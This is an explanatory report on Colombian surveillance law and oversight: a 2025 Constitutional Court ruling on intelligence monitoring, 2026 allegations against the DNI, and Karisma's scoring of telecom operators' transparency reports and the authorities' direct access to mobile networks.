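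On 3 September 2025 the Corte Constitucional declined to decide the case. It held that the claimants had misread Article 17, which expressly separates monitoring from interception, and had not shown concretely how the inter-American standards conflicted with the 2012 interpretation. The first reason barely addresses their complaint, which was that the separation exists only on paper. The court had also obtained the technical manuals of army and police intelligence in sealed envelopes, but the judge in charge returned them, reasoning that an abstract review of the law did not need them. Because the court did not rule on the merits, someone else can bring a better-argued case.

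Karisma and the Centro de Internet y Sociedad of the Universidad del Rosario intervened jointly and opposed the challenge to Article 17. According to the court, they said the claim rested on conjecture about what monitoring is. They argued that monitoring differs from interception and does not necessarily intrude on private life, that the judicial controls designed for interception would not suit it, and that only Congress could design others.

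This is hard to reconcile with the brief Karisma signed in 2022, which called the same distinction unworkable. The two texts are partly compatible, since Privacy International had conceded that a few forms of monitoring avoid communications altogether, and "not necessarily" does not rule out "often". But in 2025 Karisma relied on the Constitutional Court definition it had attacked in 2022.

CAJAR asked the court to let agencies look for unauthorised use of the spectrum and listen to open transmissions without a judge's authorisation, but to treat access to any private transmission as interception. This would address the state's practical objection while protecting phone calls.

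Karisma remained critical of the secrecy rules. It and the university said that nobody can tell what "national defence and security" covers in Article 33, which invites arbitrary refusals, and they asked the court to define it. Dejusticia, with the organisation Ocasa, argued that the law should list specific categories of secret information and base secrecy on an agency's functions.

The Procuraduría agreed that the CAJAR judgment had raised the standard for both articles, but said that Congress had to make the changes. According to the defence ministry, the Inter-American Court's deadline for those changes is in 2026. Three statutory bills (236 of 2023, 225 of 2024 and 233 of 2025) have not altered the published text of the Intelligence Law, and the official copy generated on 1 September 2026 still has Articles 17, 33 and 44 in their original form.

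### The allegations of 2026

A month later, the DNI was accused of the kind of abuse that the law was supposed to prevent. On 3 October, Semana's *La Dirección Nacional de Inteligencia (DNI) se convirtió en una "policía política"* (2026) reported that a forensic audit ordered by President Abelardo de la Espriella had found that the DNI became a political police force under his predecessor, Gustavo Petro. Rodríguez Sánchez (2026), in *Habrían 'chuzado' a Miguel Uribe y otros opositores*, relayed the report's allegation that the agency had intercepted the communications of opposition figures, including the politician Miguel Uribe. Barbosa, a former head of the Fiscalía, announced that he would file a complaint.

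More claims followed in November. The Rio Times' *Colombia Spy Agency Files Allege Spying Plan* (2026) described a 26-page DNI report alleging plans to spy on former presidents, but said nothing had been confirmed. The vice president called for an inquiry. El Universal's *Caso DNI* (2026) linked the affair to an arrested engineer who had seen secret information. These remain allegations, and the audit behind the first of them came from a president investigating his predecessor's government.

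If the DNI did intercept opponents' calls, it broke existing law, since Article 17 forbids this outside judicial proceedings. A year earlier, the DNI had assured the Constitutional Court that the difference between monitoring and interception was obvious to its officers. Semana's *Sistema para escuchar comunicaciones y dron para seguir a las guerrillas* (2026) raised separate questions about costly DNI contracts, including one for a system to listen to criminals' communications. The agency might lawfully use such a system on open radio traffic, but not on private phone calls.

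Semana's *Director del DNI, minInterior y director del Dapre, citados a control político* (2026) reported on 18 November that Senator Alfredo Deluque had summoned the DNI's director, the interior minister and the head of the president's administrative office to a debate on the audit's findings. Deluque also planned to invite former DNI directors and officials of the previous government.

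## Transparency reports, direct access and notice to users

Outsiders have few ways to find out how often the Colombian authorities intercept calls or ask operators for data. The state could publish totals, operators could publish the requests they receive, and the authorities or the operator could notify the person affected afterwards. Karisma has focused mostly on operators' reports, although no Colombian law requires them.

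### What each kind of disclosure is for

State statistics would be the most complete, because only the state can count everything it does. They could also supply some of the evidence on retention that Castañeda found missing. But neither the procedure code's interception article nor Decree 1704 requires the Fiscalía to publish totals, and the oversight reports required by the Intelligence Law are secret. The usual objection, that disclosure would harm investigations, is weak against annual totals, because a suspect who learns that prosecutors ordered several thousand interceptions last year still does not know whether he was a target.

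Operators' transparency reports provide a second count of the authorities' requests, from outside the state. Botero (2018) wrote that civil society needs these reports to check independently what the state does, and Karisma also wants customers to be able to compare companies. Secrecy is a weak objection to such reports, because Tigo already breaks down the requests it receives by authority, with separate entries for intelligence agencies and the army. Botero and Medina reported this in the 2022 edition of *¿Dónde están mis datos?* (Where is my data?), Karisma's series on internet providers.

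Unlike the totals in transparency reports, notice allows the person concerned to challenge a particular request. The need for secrecy is a serious objection to notice, since the suspect in the extortion case could throw away the phone if the operator warned him. Karisma often hears that notice is incompatible with the confidentiality of preliminary criminal investigations. Botero and Medina replied that secrecy should at least be exceptional and limited to serious crimes, as they say it is in Chile, and should not extend to every authority and every type of data. They accepted that the point needs more debate.

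The usual answer is to delay notice until it can no longer harm the investigation. Delayed notice would matter most to people the Fiscalía never charges, who may otherwise never learn that the police listened to their calls. Karisma's scoring did not fit this solution well at first, because in 2015 it gave operators a full star only if they told customers early enough to challenge the request, and half a star for later notice.

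Colombian law already has a partial notice rule. According to Botero and Medina, who cite a 2011 Constitutional Court ruling, authorities that obtain people's personal data under the data protection law must tell those people how they use it. It is unclear how this duty fits with secret investigations. The right of access in the CAJAR judgment only helps people who already suspect surveillance.

### How Karisma scores the companies

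Karisma launched the series in May 2015 with EFF, which coordinated similar projects in Mexico, Peru, Brazil and Paraguay. For the first edition, Botero and Mora examined five internet providers. Claro, UNE, Telefónica (which used the Movistar brand) and ETB together had about 91% of the country's internet subscribers, and DirecTV had recently entered the market. Each company could earn up to one star on each of five criteria:

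- whether it publishes transparency reports,
- whether it notifies users of government requests for their data,
- whether its data protection policy is public and easy to find,
- whether it publishes guides to how it handles requests and how long it keeps data,
- whether it explains how it blocks content and suspends services.

To earn a full star for transparency reports, a company had to publish the requests it received, how it answered them, how many customers it had notified, and information about its blocking of content.

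Karisma relied on what the companies had published on their websites. It showed each company its preliminary results and invited comments or more evidence. In 2018 and 2019 it held a preliminary and a final round, so companies could also change their documents between the two. By 2022 the series covered nine providers and had added criteria on subjects such as gender policy, net neutrality and direct access.

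### Who published figures

In 2015, according to EFF, none of the providers published a transparency report or any total for government data requests. Karisma still called reporting deficient in the 2017 edition. A year later, Botero counted five of seven companies that published such information, though not all gave figures for Colombia. The table shows what each company published about requests for customers' data.

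| Provider | 2015 edition | 2018 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movistar | None | General totals | Totals, with refusals |
| Tigo (UNE in 2015) | None | Accepted and refused, by type of data | By type of data and authority |
| ETB | None | Accepted and refused, by type of data | By authority, with the number accepted |
| Claro | None | None | None (figures for blocking orders only) |
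| DirecTV | None | Only international requests to its parent, AT&T | None |
| Emcali | Not assessed | None | None |
| Wom, Hughesnet, Skynet | Not assessed | Not assessed | None |

Botero gave all five companies full marks for transparency reports in 2018, including Claro, which published no figures for data requests. She also said the series had achieved its original aim of getting Colombian companies to publish such reports. That was generous, and Karisma tightened the criterion the next year to cover data requests, blocking orders and interceptions specifically. Botero and Castañeda then gave full marks only to Claro and Movistar. Tigo got none, because its latest report contained data from 2017 and left out blocking.

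Movistar had the best overall score in 2022, although it lost points because its figures were no longer on its Colombian website. Botero and Medina also looked for information on whether the mass protests of 2021 had affected government requests for data, but none of the nine companies had published any.

DirecTV was the only company that offered to notify users in the 2015, 2018, 2019 and 2022 editions, always with a qualifier such as "in most cases". Botero and Medina suspected that the company had copied a US practice that had no effect in Colombia, and suggested that it publish how often it had notified anyone.

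Karisma published the 2022 edition in March 2023. EFF lists it as the last, and no later one seems to have appeared. EFF's *¿Quién defiende tus datos en América Latina y España?* (2023) compares the national reports from ten countries and is not a new Colombian edition.

### Direct access

Normally an authority sends an interception order to the operator, which can check the order, object if it is defective, and count it. With direct access, the authority takes the communication straight from the network and the operator has nothing to count, so even better reporting would leave these interceptions out of operators' figures. Decree 1704 leaves open whether the connection points it requires give authorities direct access.

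The companies' own reports suggest that the authorities have direct access, at least to mobile networks. Claro disclosed in 2018 that it could give interception figures only for landlines, because the authorities intercept mobile calls directly. According to Botero and Castañeda, Movistar and Tigo also disclosed in 2019 that the authorities had direct access to mobile networks.

The 2022 edition is inconsistent about which companies still disclose direct access. According to its summary, Claro and Tigo stopped disclosing it, but the chapter on direct access lists both Movistar and Tigo as doing so. The chapter is more reliable because it quotes the two companies, though the quotations describe different things. Movistar wrote that the Fiscalía intercepts mobile lines directly. Tigo wrote that it hands over personal information or gives authorities direct access to the databases and systems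 that contain it, which concerns stored data, not live calls.

The companies' statements show that interception orders do not go through the operator, but the law still requires an order and a judge's review. The statements do not support Botero and Camacho's conclusion in the 2021 edition that the authorities intercept mobile communications without any order. They also do not support calling this mass surveillance, because a connection that could reach every line does not prove that the Fiscalía records every line.

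Karisma's better argument is that direct access makes abuse harder to notice. Direct access helps investigators because fewer people learn whom they are targeting. But the judge sees only the interceptions that prosecutors bring to the hearing, and if officers used the connection without an order, nobody at the company would know or be able to object. The illegal interceptions described in the CAJAR judgment make this a realistic worry.

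### What Movistar's figures leave out

Telefónica's *Informe de Transparencia en las Comunicaciones 2023* (2024) shows how direct access affects reporting. It lists interceptions in Colombia as "N/A" for 2021, 2022 and 2023, with a note that the Fiscalía carries them out directly on mobile lines. For Chile, where the company had less than half as many customer connections, the report lists 9,430 interception requests in 2023. The company cannot count interceptions in Colombia, so the missing figures do not mean that the authorities there intercept fewer calls.

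Mobile lines made up about 94% of Movistar's telephone lines in Colombia, so the gap covers almost all of them. Botero and Medina found that Movistar had reported only two landline interception requests from 2017 to 2021, both in 2018.

Telefónica reported 16,983 requests for metadata in Colombia in 2021, 21,677 in 2022 and 21,614 in 2023. The 2023 requests affected 64,843 connections, about three per request, and the company refused 865 requests (4%). Telefónica describes the yearly totals as estimates, and nobody audits them.

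If the suspect in the extortion case were a Movistar customer, this total would include the prosecutor's request for last year's call list, but no published figure would show that she had recorded his mobile calls for six months.

Even the metadata total is hard to interpret, because Telefónica does not break it down by authority or type of data. The company cites Article 44 of the Intelligence Law as one legal basis for these requests, but it lists only authorities with criminal investigation powers, from the Fiscalía to mayors and traffic authorities, so it is unclear whether the total includes requests from intelligence agencies. In Brazil, Telefónica's metadata category also covers customers' names and addresses, so the Colombian total may mix subscriber data with call records. The total might also exclude subscriber searches that the police make with their own login.

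The number of refusals is also a poor measure of how well Telefónica protects privacy. The company rejects any request that does not come through its official channel, so some of the 865 refused requests may have been sent to the wrong office.

### What the scores can show

Karisma acknowledges that the main limit of the series is that it scores what companies publish, not what they do. The scores cannot show whether Movistar's figures are accurate or whether DirecTV has ever notified a customer. They also don't measure the amount of surveillance, so the Fiscalía could double its mobile interceptions without changing any company's score. Scores from different years are hard to compare because Karisma has repeatedly made the criteria stricter. It attributed the lower scores of 2019 to this change, not to worse policies.

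Transparency has improved since 2015, but it is difficult to say how much of the improvement Karisma caused. By 2018 the parent companies of Movistar, Tigo and DirecTV all published global transparency reports. The 2023 report from Telefónica, Movistar's parent, covers eleven countries, so its Colombian figures might well have appeared without any pressure from Karisma.

ETB is the best evidence of Karisma's influence, because it is a Colombian company with no foreign parent to copy and by 2018 had published transparency reports for two years running. Companies also met Karisma's researchers and showed them changes before the final scores, which suggests that the series affected at least how some of them presented their policies. But Claro still did not publish figures for data requests, and Emcali still did not publish a report.

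### The sale of Movistar

Movistar's figures appeared in a report by Telefónica, which no longer owns the company. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Telefónica, announced in February that Telefónica had completed the sale of its 67.5% stake to Millicom, the owner of Tigo. *Movistar desaparece en Colombia y ahora es Tigo* (Valbuena Larrota, 2026) reported that Millicom began to replace the Movistar brand with Tigo in October. *Tigo despide a Movistar en Colombia* (TeleSemana, 2026) put the merged company's market share at 40.7%, against 44.5% for Claro.

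There is no clear evidence yet that the sale has changed reporting. Telefónica's report for 2023, published in July 2024, well before the sale closed, appears to be the latest with Colombian figures. If Millicom applies Tigo's format to the merged company, former Movistar customers will get the breakdown by authority and type of data that Telefónica's report lacked. They could also lose Telefónica's statement that the Fiscalía intercepts mobile lines directly, which was the clearest public description of direct access in Colombia.
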